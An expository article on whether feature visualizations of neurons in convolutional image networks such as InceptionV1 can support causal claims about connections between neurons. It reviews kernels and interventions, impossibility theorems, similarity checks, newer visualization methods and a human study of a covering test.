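# Using feature visualizations to find causal connections between neurons in convolutional networks

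## Neurons, feature visualizations and three meanings of "connection"

Feature visualization is a technique for studying artificial neural networks that recognize images. A researcher picks a neuron in the network and has a computer synthesize an image that makes it respond as strongly as possible. The researcher then uses the image, which might show a curve, a patch of fur or the front of a car, as a label for the neuron. Since about 2018 researchers have also used these labels to infer how neurons in one layer compute their responses from neurons in the layer before, by labeling the neurons in both layers and looking at the numerical weights between them. Their conclusions are causal, and the pictures alone cannot establish them. A typical one is that a car detector fires because wheel detectors fired in the lower part of its view and window detectors in the upper part.

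### Convolution, kernels and ReLU

The design of convolutional neural networks goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to bars of light at a particular angle and place. Kunihiko Fukushima turned this finding into a working model in 1980 by applying one small grid of weights at every location of an image (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*). Modern networks still slide a grid across the image, multiplying each weight by the value underneath it and adding up the products at each position. This operation, called convolution, produces a map with one number per position. For example, a grid with positive weights in its left column and negative weights in its right column gives a large sum at a vertical edge with a bright area on the left and a dark one on the right, and a sum near zero on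 a blank wall.

A neuron is one such detector, applied at every position. Some papers call it a channel, unit, filter or feature map, and some reserve "neuron" for the detector at a single position. The first layer has only the red, green and blue values of the image to work on, but every later layer works on the maps of the layer before it. A downstream neuron (one in a later layer) therefore needs a separate grid of weights for each upstream neuron it draws on, and each of these grids is a kernel. The manual page for PyTorch's *Conv2d*, the convolution routine in a widely used software library, gives the exact rule. For a downstream neuron $j$ and upstream neurons $i$ it comes to

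$$z_j = b_j + \sum_i K_{ij} \star a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation map of neuron $i$, $K_{ij}$ is the kernel from $i$ to $j$, $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $\star$ is the sliding multiply-and-add. At a single position $(x, y)$ this means

$$z_j(x,y) = b_j + \sum_i \sum_{u,v} K_{ij}(u,v)\, a_i(x+u,\, y+v).$$

(Mathematicians call this cross-correlation and keep "convolution" for a version with the kernel flipped. People who build networks mostly ignore the difference.)

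The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number in the map with zero, so the neuron's activation is $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$. A stack of convolutions with nothing between them would amount to one large weighted sum of pixels, and one neuron's influence on another would be the same for every image. ReLU lets that influence vary between images. Because ReLU also keeps upstream activations from being negative, a positive weight pushes the downstream neuron toward firing when the upstream neuron fires, and a negative weight pushes it away from firing.

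Much of the work on connections between neurons concerns a single network, InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Going deeper with convolutions* under the name GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers with weights, applies a ReLU after every convolution, and outputs 1,000 scores, one for each category of object. Most of its layers belong to modules that run 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 kernels in parallel and stack the resulting maps. To save computation, a 1×1 convolution first reduces the number of upstream maps. In module 3b, for example, it reduces 256 upstream maps to 32 before the 5×5 kernels compute 96 neurons from them.

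The network learned its weights from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection has 14,197,122 labeled images in 21,841 categories, but "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to the smaller 1,000-category benchmark from the 2012 competition. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 dog breeds among those 1,000 categories, which partly explains why InceptionV1 has so many neurons for dog heads and snouts.

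### From image to neuron, and from neuron to neuron

To make a feature visualization, the computer starts from random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, under constraints that keep the image from filling with meaningless fine patterns. An older method is to search a dataset for the real images that activate the neuron most, called its dataset examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that synthesizing images separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. If the top photographs all show dogs on grass, we can't tell from them whether fur or grass matters. In an image made from noise, grass should appear only if it raises the activation.

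Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the program of studying circuits in InceptionV1, that feature visualization "establishes a causal link", since everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. This is true of the link between the image and the neuron, but it does not carry over to a link between two neurons. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, put the method into causal notation, which makes this limit easy to see. Feature visualization treats everything between the pixels and the chosen neuron as a single function and searches for the input that maximizes it. All the upstream neurons are inside that function, and the experimenter never changes one of them separately.

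Suppose the visualization of a car neuron contains wheels, and the visualization of a neuron one layer earlier shows only wheels. The wheel neuron may drive the car neuron, but the visualizations can't establish that it does. Both neurons would still fire on wheels if the kernel between them were all zeros and the car neuron responded to wheels through a dozen other neurons that fire for tires, hubcaps and dark circles. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. Their toy network has two neurons with opposite response patterns, which suggest an inhibitory connection between them, but recordings of activity cannot establish that one exists.

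So a visualization has a smaller role in the inference. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a variable name that an engineer makes up while reverse-engineering a compiled program. A good visualization makes the weights easier to understand, as a good name makes code easier to read, but the weights determine what the network computes.

### Direct weights, causal effects and effects on the output

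Even when the kernels are known, the statement that neuron A "is connected to" neuron B is ambiguous. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) complain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers. They are writing about language models, but "connection" has the same problem in vision networks.

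A connection can mean a direct weight, the kernel between two neurons in adjacent layers. Anyone with a copy of the network can read this weight without running an image, and it is the same for all images. In InceptionV1, the kernels that Olah and colleagues display are approximations. Because of the 1×1 squeezing step, each is the product of two sets of weights, ignoring one ReLU. A kernel can also contain both positive and negative weights. Wheels low in the car detector's window excite it and wheels high in the window inhibit it, so "excitatory" describes a position in the kernel better than it describes the pair of neurons.

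"Connection" can also mean a causal effect, which is how much the downstream neuron's activation changes when someone changes the upstream neuron's activation and keeps the image the same. This effect is defined for a particular image and a particular change.

An example with two upstream neurons shows how far the effect of removing a neuron can differ from its weight. Suppose the upstream neurons have activations $a$ and $b$, the downstream neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(2a - 3b)$, and "removing" an upstream neuron means setting its activation to zero.

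| $a$ | $b$ | $2a - 3b$ | Output | Output with $a$ removed | Output with $b$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

When both neurons fire at 1, removing $a$ changes nothing and removing $b$ raises the output from 0 to 2. When $b$ is silent, removing $a$ lowers the output from 2 to 0. The weights are 2 and −3 throughout; only the effects differ. In general, changing an upstream activation by $\Delta$ through a weight $w$ changes the output by

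$$\text{ReLU}(z + w\Delta) - \text{ReLU}(z),$$

which is guaranteed to equal the simple product $w\Delta$ only if the sum is at or above zero both before and after. In the last row of the table, removing $b$ stays above zero and raises the output by exactly 3. Removing $a$ does not: the product is −4, but the output can fall only from 1 to 0.

The measured effect also depends on how the experimenter changes $a$. At $a = b = 1$, removing $a$ does nothing, but doubling it raises the output from 0 to 1, so "$a$ has no effect on this image" is true only for the first experiment. The effect also depends on what else the experimenter has already altered. Once $b$ is gone, removing $a$ lowers the output by 2. One could average the effects of removing $a$ with and without $b$, and credit $a$ with 1. This is the idea behind the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Liu and colleagues point out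 that for $k$ interacting paths the full calculation takes $2^{k-1}$ situations for each path, which is impractical for a layer with hundreds of neurons.

The remaining sense of "connection" is an effect on the network's output, such as the score for one category. This effect can have the opposite sign from both the weight and the effect on the next neuron. Suppose the example neuron feeds the score for "sports car" through a weight of −1, and nothing else changes. At $a = b = 1$, the neuron $b$ holds the example neuron at zero, which keeps the score 2 points higher than it would be without $b$. The effect of $b$ on the score is therefore positive, although its weight and its effect on the example neuron are both negative.

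Full-sized networks show something similar. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each neuron in selected layers of ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, contributed to the top category score on 50,000 images. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, but the contributions were both positive and negative, so a highly active neuron can lower the score. In every layer the researchers examined, contributions were also concentrated in fewer neurons than activations were. Their standard method accumulates gradients (rates of change) along a path from a baseline input to the real one, which can give different results from removing neurons. For $\text{ReLU}(2a - 3b)$ at $a = b = 1$, with a baseline of zero, the method gives both inputs a score of 0, even though removing $b$ changes the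 output by 2.

A neuron can also have little effect on the output despite strong connections along the way, because their contributions can cancel. Liu and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits and picked a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for 3. They measured all 16,384 paths leading from that neuron through the next two layers. The positive and negative contributions along those paths were about as large as in cases where the neuron had a big net effect, but they canceled out.

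### Intervention, and the network as a known causal model

The deliberate change in all these experiments is called an intervention in causal inference, the study of how to establish causes from data. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a general definition in *Causal Abstraction*. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, a function that computes its value from the other variables. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables with constants and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. In the usual notation, $do(a := 0)$ means that $a$ is 0 whatever the image contains, $b$ is computed from the image as before, and everything downstream is recomputed.

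Intervening on $a$ or $b$ is different from looking at images on which it happens to be 0. In a dataset where $b$ fires at 1 only when $a$ fires at 2, and both are silent on all other images, the example neuron would output 1 whenever $b$ fires and 0 otherwise. From these recordings, $b$ would look like an excitatory input. But setting $b$ to 0 on an image where both fire would raise the output from 1 to 4.

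Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, arranged causal questions on a ladder, which Joshi and colleagues apply to research on how networks work internally. Associations are on the lowest rung (do these neurons fire on the same images?), interventions are on the second (does changing one neuron change the other?), and counterfactuals are on the top (on this very image, would changing one have changed the other?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next rung up. Dataset examples show associations. A feature visualization is an intervention on the image, but showing that one neuron drives another requires an intervention on a neuron.

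Researchers can test a counterfactual claim about a single neuron in a vision network by fixing the neuron's activation and running the network again on the same image. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic in this case. Their worry is more justified when the claim relies on a label for the neuron. Setting a neuron to zero is a well-defined operation, but whether it also removes "wheels" from the rest of the computation depends on whether the label "wheel detector" was correct and on how many other neurons respond to wheels.

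In most sciences the mechanisms are unknown, but an experimenter studying a neural network has all of them. Hesse and colleagues write the whole network as a causal model in which each layer is a fixed function of the one before, and the random terms that such models normally include are set to zero. Geiger and colleagues observe that in an obvious sense we already know every low-level causal fact about such a system, and can measure and manipulate its parts with a precision nobody has for the weather or an economy. We still lack an account of the network that a person can follow.

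The curve detectors of InceptionV1, neurons in module 3b that fire for curved edges at a given angle, show the size of the problem. Based on the layer sizes in the original design, a neuron connected to 256 upstream neurons by 5×5 kernels has 6,400 weights once the squeezing step is multiplied out. Olah and colleagues summarize such a neuron in one sentence, saying that simpler curve detectors at a similar angle excite it at each point along the curve and those at the opposite angle inhibit it. They add that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights, and Voss and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of the neuron's behavior those weights explain.

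A summary like this is a small causal model, and it can be false. Geiger and colleagues define a simplified model as faithful, roughly, to the extent that intervening on it gives the same result as the matching intervention on the network. "Neuron $a$ excites the output" is a readable account of $\text{ReLU}(2a - 3b)$, but it fails this standard at $a = b = 1$, where removing $a$ does not change the output. "The output is positive only when $b$ is below two thirds of $a$" is nearly as readable and always true, but it does not specify how large the output is. For a neuron with 6,400 weights, any sentence short enough to read will leave out most of them, and only experiments on the network can show whether the omitted weights mattered.

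## What a feature visualization shows about why a neuron fires

Researchers describe circuits using labels such as "wheel detector", and in the work on InceptionV1 those labels come largely from feature visualizations. If a label is wrong, the description of the connection will be wrong too, even if the researcher has read the kernel correctly. How far to trust a label depends on how the visualization was generated and on whether the neuron responds to photographs for the same reasons it responds to the visualization.

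### Gradient ascent and its constraints

For any image, a computer can calculate how much a neuron's activation would rise or fall if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these rates for all pixels is the gradient. If $f(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, the goal is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x).$$

For a deep network this function usually has many separate peaks, so the computer settles for one it can reach by climbing. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update rule as

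$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. At each step the computer runs the network on the current image, works backward through the layers to get the gradient, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation. It stops after a fixed number of steps. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced this method, activation maximization, in 2009.

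The researcher has to choose which number to maximize. A neuron has a map of activations, and most of the images in *Feature Visualization* were made by maximizing the whole map instead of its value at a single position. This favors images that repeat the same pattern across the frame. For an output unit, the researcher can maximize either the raw score for a category or the probability that the network computes from all the scores. Raw scores gave better images. The easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of competing categories, so an image made to raise the probability of "cat" may show evidence against "dog" and very little of what a cat looks like.

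Plain gradient ascent produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but does not form a recognizable picture. This noise is similar to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways people barely notice so that a network misclassifies them. The causes of the noise are only partly understood, but one seems to be that layers which shrink the maps leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

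Researchers therefore add constraints, or regularizers. Some penalize differences between neighboring pixels or blur the image at each step, which suppresses noise but also real edges. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. The strongest constraint is a learned prior, in which a second model trained on real images keeps the visualization similar to a photograph.

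A further technique changes how the computer represents the image. Instead of adjusting pixels, it adjusts the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that add up to the image (its Fourier coefficients), scaled so that fine waves have no head start. In the notation of *Feature Accentuation* (2024), the search becomes

$$z^* = \arg\max_z f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))\big),$$

where $z$ holds the wave strengths, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns them into pixels and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The standard recipe in *Feature Visualization* takes 2,560 steps. At each one the computer pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. Changing the representation leaves the peaks of $f$ where they were, but it can change which peak the ascent reaches. The article leaves open whether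 it merely speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer.

### The argument that the image isolates causes

The case that Olah and colleagues make for a causal link, combined with the contrast to dataset examples in *Feature Visualization*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The image starts as random noise, with nothing recognizable in it.
2. The computer makes each change because it raises the neuron's activation.
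3. So whatever is recognizable in the finished image helps make the neuron fire.
4. A photograph may contain things for other reasons.
5. So the visualization isolates causes, and dataset examples show only correlations.

To label a neuron in a circuit with its feature visualization, a researcher has to assume that what makes the neuron fire on the visualization also makes it fire on photographs.

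Starting from noise mostly supports the argument. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) note that areas of the image irrelevant to the target stay mostly unchanged during optimization, and they hide these areas with a transparency mask. But the starting point also affects which peak gradient ascent reaches. Researchers have deliberately started from different photographs to get different images for the same neuron.

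The claim that every change raises the activation is true of plain gradient ascent and false once there are regularizers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this precise. Suppose the computer maximizes $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $s$ is the activation, $R$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ is its weight. The result is the single most probable image under a distribution proportional to

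$$e^{s(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}.$$

The second factor, the penalty, acts as a hidden assumption about what images look like. A smooth patch in the result may appear because smooth patches activate the neuron or because they lower the penalty.

How much this matters depends on the regularizer. A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels contains no information about snouts, so a snout in the image must come from the network. The penalty can still remove fine texture, so a smooth image is poor evidence that the neuron ignores texture. A learned prior is a bigger problem because it has been fitted to photographs in which dogs often stand on grass, so it may add grass even if the neuron doesn't respond to it. *Feature Visualization* notes that with such priors it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. It also reports that unrelated details such as eyes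 can appear when a term is added to make several images of one neuron differ from each other.

Even content that raises a neuron's activation may not be necessary for the neuron to fire. For example, the ordinary visualization of neuron 143 in module 4a of InceptionV1 has eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several different images for the neuron, some had no eyes and one had edges curving upward, but all had fur. The dataset examples were also consistent with a fur detector, and they included a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron. Someone who saw only the first image might have looked for strong connections from eye detectors.

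The difference between feature visualizations and dataset examples is also smaller than the argument implies. Looking at the photographs that most activate a neuron gives only correlations, but a researcher can experiment on a photograph too. Olah and colleagues rotated photographs that activated one curve detector and found that it gradually stopped firing as the detector for the next orientation started. Rotating a photograph intervenes on the input just as gradient ascent does, and it starts from the kind of image the network was trained on.

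### What a maximum leaves open

A more basic limit, which better regularizers cannot remove, is that feature visualizations don't show how a neuron responds to inputs between its most and least activating ones. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the functions $x$ and $x^{10}$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so the most and least activating inputs are the same for both. At $x = 0.8$, however, they give 0.8 and about 0.11. If $x$ measures how closely a shape resembles a perfect wheel, a neuron that computes $x$ responds in proportion to the resemblance, while one that computes $x^{10}$ hardly responds until the wheel is nearly perfect. On real photographs, the second neuron would pass much less activity downstream, even with identical kernels.

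*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) turns this observation into a set of theorems. It treats a unit as a function $f$ from images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. The theorems assume that the observer has ideal visualizations, meaning the exact inputs at which $f$ is lowest and highest, and knows the values of $f$ there. A "decoder" is any rule, human or automatic, that uses these two inputs and two values to predict $f(x)$ for every other image.

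One decoder always works to a limited extent. It predicts the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum for every image, and can never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that for many classes of function no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every $f$ in the class and every decoder $D$, the class contains a function $f'$ with the same visualizations as $f$ for which

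$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(x) \right| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof uses two functions. One stays at the minimum until halfway between the lowest and highest points and then climbs. The other climbs immediately, reaches the maximum at the halfway point and stays there. At the halfway point they differ by the whole range, so any single prediction there must be off by at least half the range for one of them.

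A companion theorem covers an easier task, predicting only whether $f(x)$ is nearer to the maximum or to the minimum. The functions $x$ and $x^{10}$ illustrate this as well, since they fall on opposite sides of one half for every $x$ between 0.5 and about 0.93. The results by class are:

| What the observer knows about the function | Can the visualizations guarantee an accurate prediction of $f(x)$? | Can they guarantee which extreme $f(x)$ is nearer to? |
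|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimize its expected error | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat or sloping linear pieces) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (only rises or only falls) | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No, though the error bound drops from a half to a quarter of the range | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
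| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The row for affine functions with several inputs is the one closest to the problem of connections. A variation on the proof shows why. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the activations of two upstream neurons, both between 0 and 1, and compare two possible downstream neurons:

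$$0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9.$$

Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and their minimum of 0 when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. But the first depends mainly on excitation from $x_1$, and the second mainly on inhibition from $x_2$. When both upstream neurons fire fully, the first function outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1. Here the extremes show the sign of each connection but not which one matters more. Geirhos and colleagues note that for affine functions a suitable regularizer could make the prediction reliable. For instance, a penalty on large inputs would make the optimization favor whichever input had the larger weight.

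These are worst-case results. They show that every function has a misleading partner $f'$, but they don't estimate how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open problem, although they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily learn. The measure of error is also strict, since one badly predicted image counts as failure. The observer in the theorems knows only the function's extremes, whereas someone studying a circuit also has the weights and can run the network on any image.

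The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand from a visualization, and weak evidence supports this. Across 84 InceptionV1 units, people did better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the ascent (rank correlation of −0.36). The straightness of the whole path made no detectable difference.

### The similarity check on InceptionV1

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in practice. They reasoned that if a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They tested units in the last layer of an ordinary InceptionV1 because each has a known category, while what a hidden neuron detects is a matter of interpretation.

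For each image and each layer, they recorded the activity as a long list of numbers, one for every neuron at every position. They then compared pairs of images with Spearman's rank correlation. This replaces the numbers in each list with their ranks and measures how well the two orderings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. For every layer they computed the average correlation between

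- natural images of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$
- natural images of different classes, $r_{\text{diff}}$
- natural images and visualizations of the same class, $r_{\text{vis}}$.

They put the results for all layers on a common scale:

$$\text{normalized similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The score is 1 if the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. If the three correlations in a layer were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21, the score would be 0.1.

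The full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, because InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sublayers and the largest holds 802,816 values per image. The researchers picked 10 classes at random, made 10 visualizations for each, and compared only a sample of the possible pairs. They discarded photographs that the network misclassified, left out the few layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, and smoothed the visualization curve across neighboring layers.

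The normalized similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, photographs of cats had about as much in common with photographs of airplanes or pizza as with the network's visualization of "cat". Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, two other ways of comparing the lists, gave the same result.

To check whether any unusual image would fail such a test, the researchers recomputed the baselines with photographs from two other collections, ImageNet-V2, which has the same categories but newly gathered images, and NINCO, which contains only objects outside the ImageNet categories. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary shift in the kind of photograph does not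 explain the failure. The researchers acknowledge that visualizations might still be unusual in a more extreme way.

The check has weaknesses. It compares activity position by position, so an image with the right parts in the wrong places loses similarity even if it activates the right neurons. Photographs of the same class also differ in layout, which lowers the upper baseline too, but probably by less than repeating one motif across the frame lowers a visualization's score. The normalization also magnifies small differences in layers where the baselines are close together. Geirhos and colleagues call passing the check necessary but not sufficient for a visualization to be trustworthy, and warn that even the higher similarity in late layers does not mean that the activity arrived by the same path.

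The main consequence for tracing connections is that a visualization is a poor substitute for a photograph. If we run the visualization of a car unit through the network, the upstream neurons that fire are the ones that drive the unit for that image. On photographs of cars, other neurons may contribute most of the unit's activation, because the kernels stay the same but a weight contributes only where its upstream neuron is active.

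We can infer much less from this result about the labels of early neurons. The low scores in early layers come from visualizations of output units as they pass through those layers. The experiment did not visualize early neurons, so it provides no evidence that the image of a curve detector in module 3b is misleading. That image passes through only a few layers before it reaches its target, which leaves less room for an alternative route, although the last-layer results can't verify this.

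Geirhos and colleagues also showed that it is possible to build networks whose visualizations misrepresent their behavior on natural images.

### Names for exploration, with other tests beside them

Researchers who work on circuits can reasonably reply to much of this that their argument does not depend on the visualization. They use it only to name the neuron, and *Visualizing Weights* compares it to a variable name. A name can be useful without specifying the neuron's response to every input, so the theorems do not count against this use. But a name can still mislead if, for example, a neuron called "dog head" actually responds to fur. The kernel that connects it to a dog detector will then seem to assemble heads into dogs when it is only collecting texture.

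Researchers also pair visualizations with dataset examples. According to Olah and colleagues, the visualization provides a causal link to the input, while the dataset examples show how the neuron behaves in practice and whether a second kind of stimulus activates it. Adding dataset examples partly addresses the concern raised by the similarity check, because photographs are by definition processed like photographs. But the theorems also apply to dataset examples, since two functions can agree on the ten most activating photographs and differ almost everywhere else.

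To answer the theorems, researchers have to measure how a neuron responds to inputs that do not maximally activate it. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues looked at photographs that activated the neurons only moderately, and found less perfect curves or curves at slightly different angles. They also drew artificial curves, varying the angle, curvature and background, and found that the neurons fired only near the expected angle and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. A test like this would immediately distinguish $x$ from $x^{10}$. They give seven arguments for the label "curve detector", three of them based on weights, and still allow that some rare or weaker stimulus could activate the neurons. Few neurons have been studied this closely. For a neuron that seems to detect dog heads in any pose, the same essay describes the combination of visualization and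 dataset examples as "already quite a strong argument".

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with other methods. The two groups disagree less about practice than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. A researcher can use visualizations to form the hypothesis that wheel detectors feed a car detector, and to choose which kernel to inspect first, but should not then count the same visualizations as evidence that the connection works that way.

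### Newer methods and the similarity check

Several newer methods try to make visualizations look more like photographs, but a network may still process a realistic visualization differently from a real photograph. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) labeled hidden neurons by the concepts they respond to in real images, then compared their activations on real images and on fake ones matched for content. The activations differed significantly, so realistic visualizations still need to be checked for this difference.

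*Feature Accentuation* passes a version of it. The method starts from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever activates the neuron, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It measures that distance by the activity in an intermediate layer, $f_\ell$, and not in pixels:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))\big) - \lambda \left\| f_\ell\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))\big) - f_\ell\big(\tau(x_0)\big) \right\|.$$

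When similarity was measured by Pearson correlation averaged over all layers, ordinary visualizations again scored poorly. The accentuated images resembled photographs of their class even more than those photographs resembled each other. This is partly a result of the method, since the images start as photographs and the penalty keeps their internal activity close to where it began. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), they drifted toward ordinary visualizations. With a very large $\lambda$, similarity was very high in early layers but lower in later ones.

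Some accentuated images passed the check but were still not good explanations. When the researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to raise its "school bus" score, the image changed substantially, although that score was among those the iguana suppressed most. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends using an attribution map to show changes only in the areas of the original photograph that contributed to the activation.

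*VITAL* matches an image to reference photographs, such as the patches that most activate a neuron, instead of maximizing an activation. It adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as in the references, by sorting both lists of activations and reducing the differences between values of the same rank. This discourages repeated motifs, which would produce too many high values. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of *VITAL*'s class images to the intended class, compared with 21.3% for the standard Fourier method and 29.4% for MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the strength of each wave to that of a typical photograph and optimizes only the waves' alignment. So with those two methods, an image optimized to raise one class score often raised another score more.

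The main evaluation of *VITAL* does not include the layer-by-layer similarity check. Görgün and colleagues do report that, in the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, their images are much closer to photographs than those of MACO or the Fourier method. This is an easier test than one in earlier layers, because even ordinary visualizations came closer to photographs in the late layers of InceptionV1. *VITAL* should have an advantage in the layers where it matches the distribution of values, although this does not guarantee the same values at the same positions.

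Using reference photographs also brings back the problem that optimization was supposed to solve. If the top patches for an ear detector contain grass, matching them will put grass in the image. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target neuron. They estimate relevance by passing the target's activation backward through the network and dividing it among the upstream neurons. In one of their examples, a background neuron was strongly active but had little relevance to the ear detector. Whether the image isolates causes now depends on the accuracy of that estimate, because the computer no longer adds everything to raise the target's activation.

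Other methods rely on image generators. *DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text, and adjusts the prompt until the picture activates the chosen neurons. Its activation objective depends only on how strongly those neurons fire, so a realistic picture could reach a high activation through different upstream neurons than a photograph would. Zhou and colleagues add that a prompt can steer the generator only toward things that are easy to describe in words, which excludes many of the patterns hidden neurons respond to.

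Their own method, EnergyDPS, guides a generator directly with the activation. It aims to draw images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $\beta$ controls how strongly the activation $s$ counts. At $\beta = 0$ the results are ordinary images, and as $\beta$ grows, strongly activating ones become more common. Drawing a sample is different from finding the peak. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet a typical sequence has about 400 tails. Zhou and colleagues argue that the image at the peak of an activation can be just as unrepresentative.

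They tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a more recent vision model, using features rather than individual neurons. The features came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of rarely active features. On 100 random features, at roughly equal activation, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality and MACO scored 0.42. Raters also found the EnergyDPS images clearer. Neither comparison measured whether the images activate the same intermediate neurons as photographs do, and the main experiments do not include the similarity check.

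Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that affect the model. The preference can also add patterns that don't affect the neuron. Because $p$ contains dogs on grass, samples for a fur detector will tend to contain grass whether or not the detector responds to it. A researcher would have to remove the grass and measure the activation again to find out whether it does.

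## Whether people can predict interventions from visualizations

Removing the grass from a photograph and measuring the neuron again is an intervention on the image. Someone who knows what makes the neuron fire should be able to predict the result without running the network. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a test. If a visualization shows that a neuron responds to dogs' heads, someone who has seen it should expect the activation to drop when a plain square covers the head and to stay about the same when the square covers the tail. People can take the test without knowing anything about neural networks, and their answers are checked against the neuron's measured activations.

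### The covering test

The researchers picked 18 neurons in InceptionV1, two from each of its nine modules. One of each pair came from the branch with 3×3 kernels and the other from the pooling branch, which first takes the largest activation in each small neighborhood. For each trial, they took a photograph that activated the neuron very strongly and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels with the average color of the pixels underneath. They tried every position for the square and kept the two copies of the photograph with the lowest and highest activation. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

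Five groups of crowdworkers saw different reference images next to the two copies:

- nine synthetic visualizations, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*
- nine photographs that strongly activate the neuron
- five such photographs and four visualizations
- nine such photographs, blurred except for the patch that matters most to the neuron
- no reference images.

Of the 323 crowdworkers who took part, the analysis includes the 250 (50 per group) who passed checks such as a minimum reading time and a few trials with obvious answers. The paper's first two authors also answered all the trials, as experts.

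The crowdworkers chose correctly in 67 or 68% of trials with synthetic visualizations (the paper gives both figures), 66 to 67% with the other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. The visualizations therefore helped, but no more than photographs did, which counts against the argument that synthetic images isolate causes better. Combining the two kinds of image, as circuits researchers recommend for labeling neurons, did not raise the score either.

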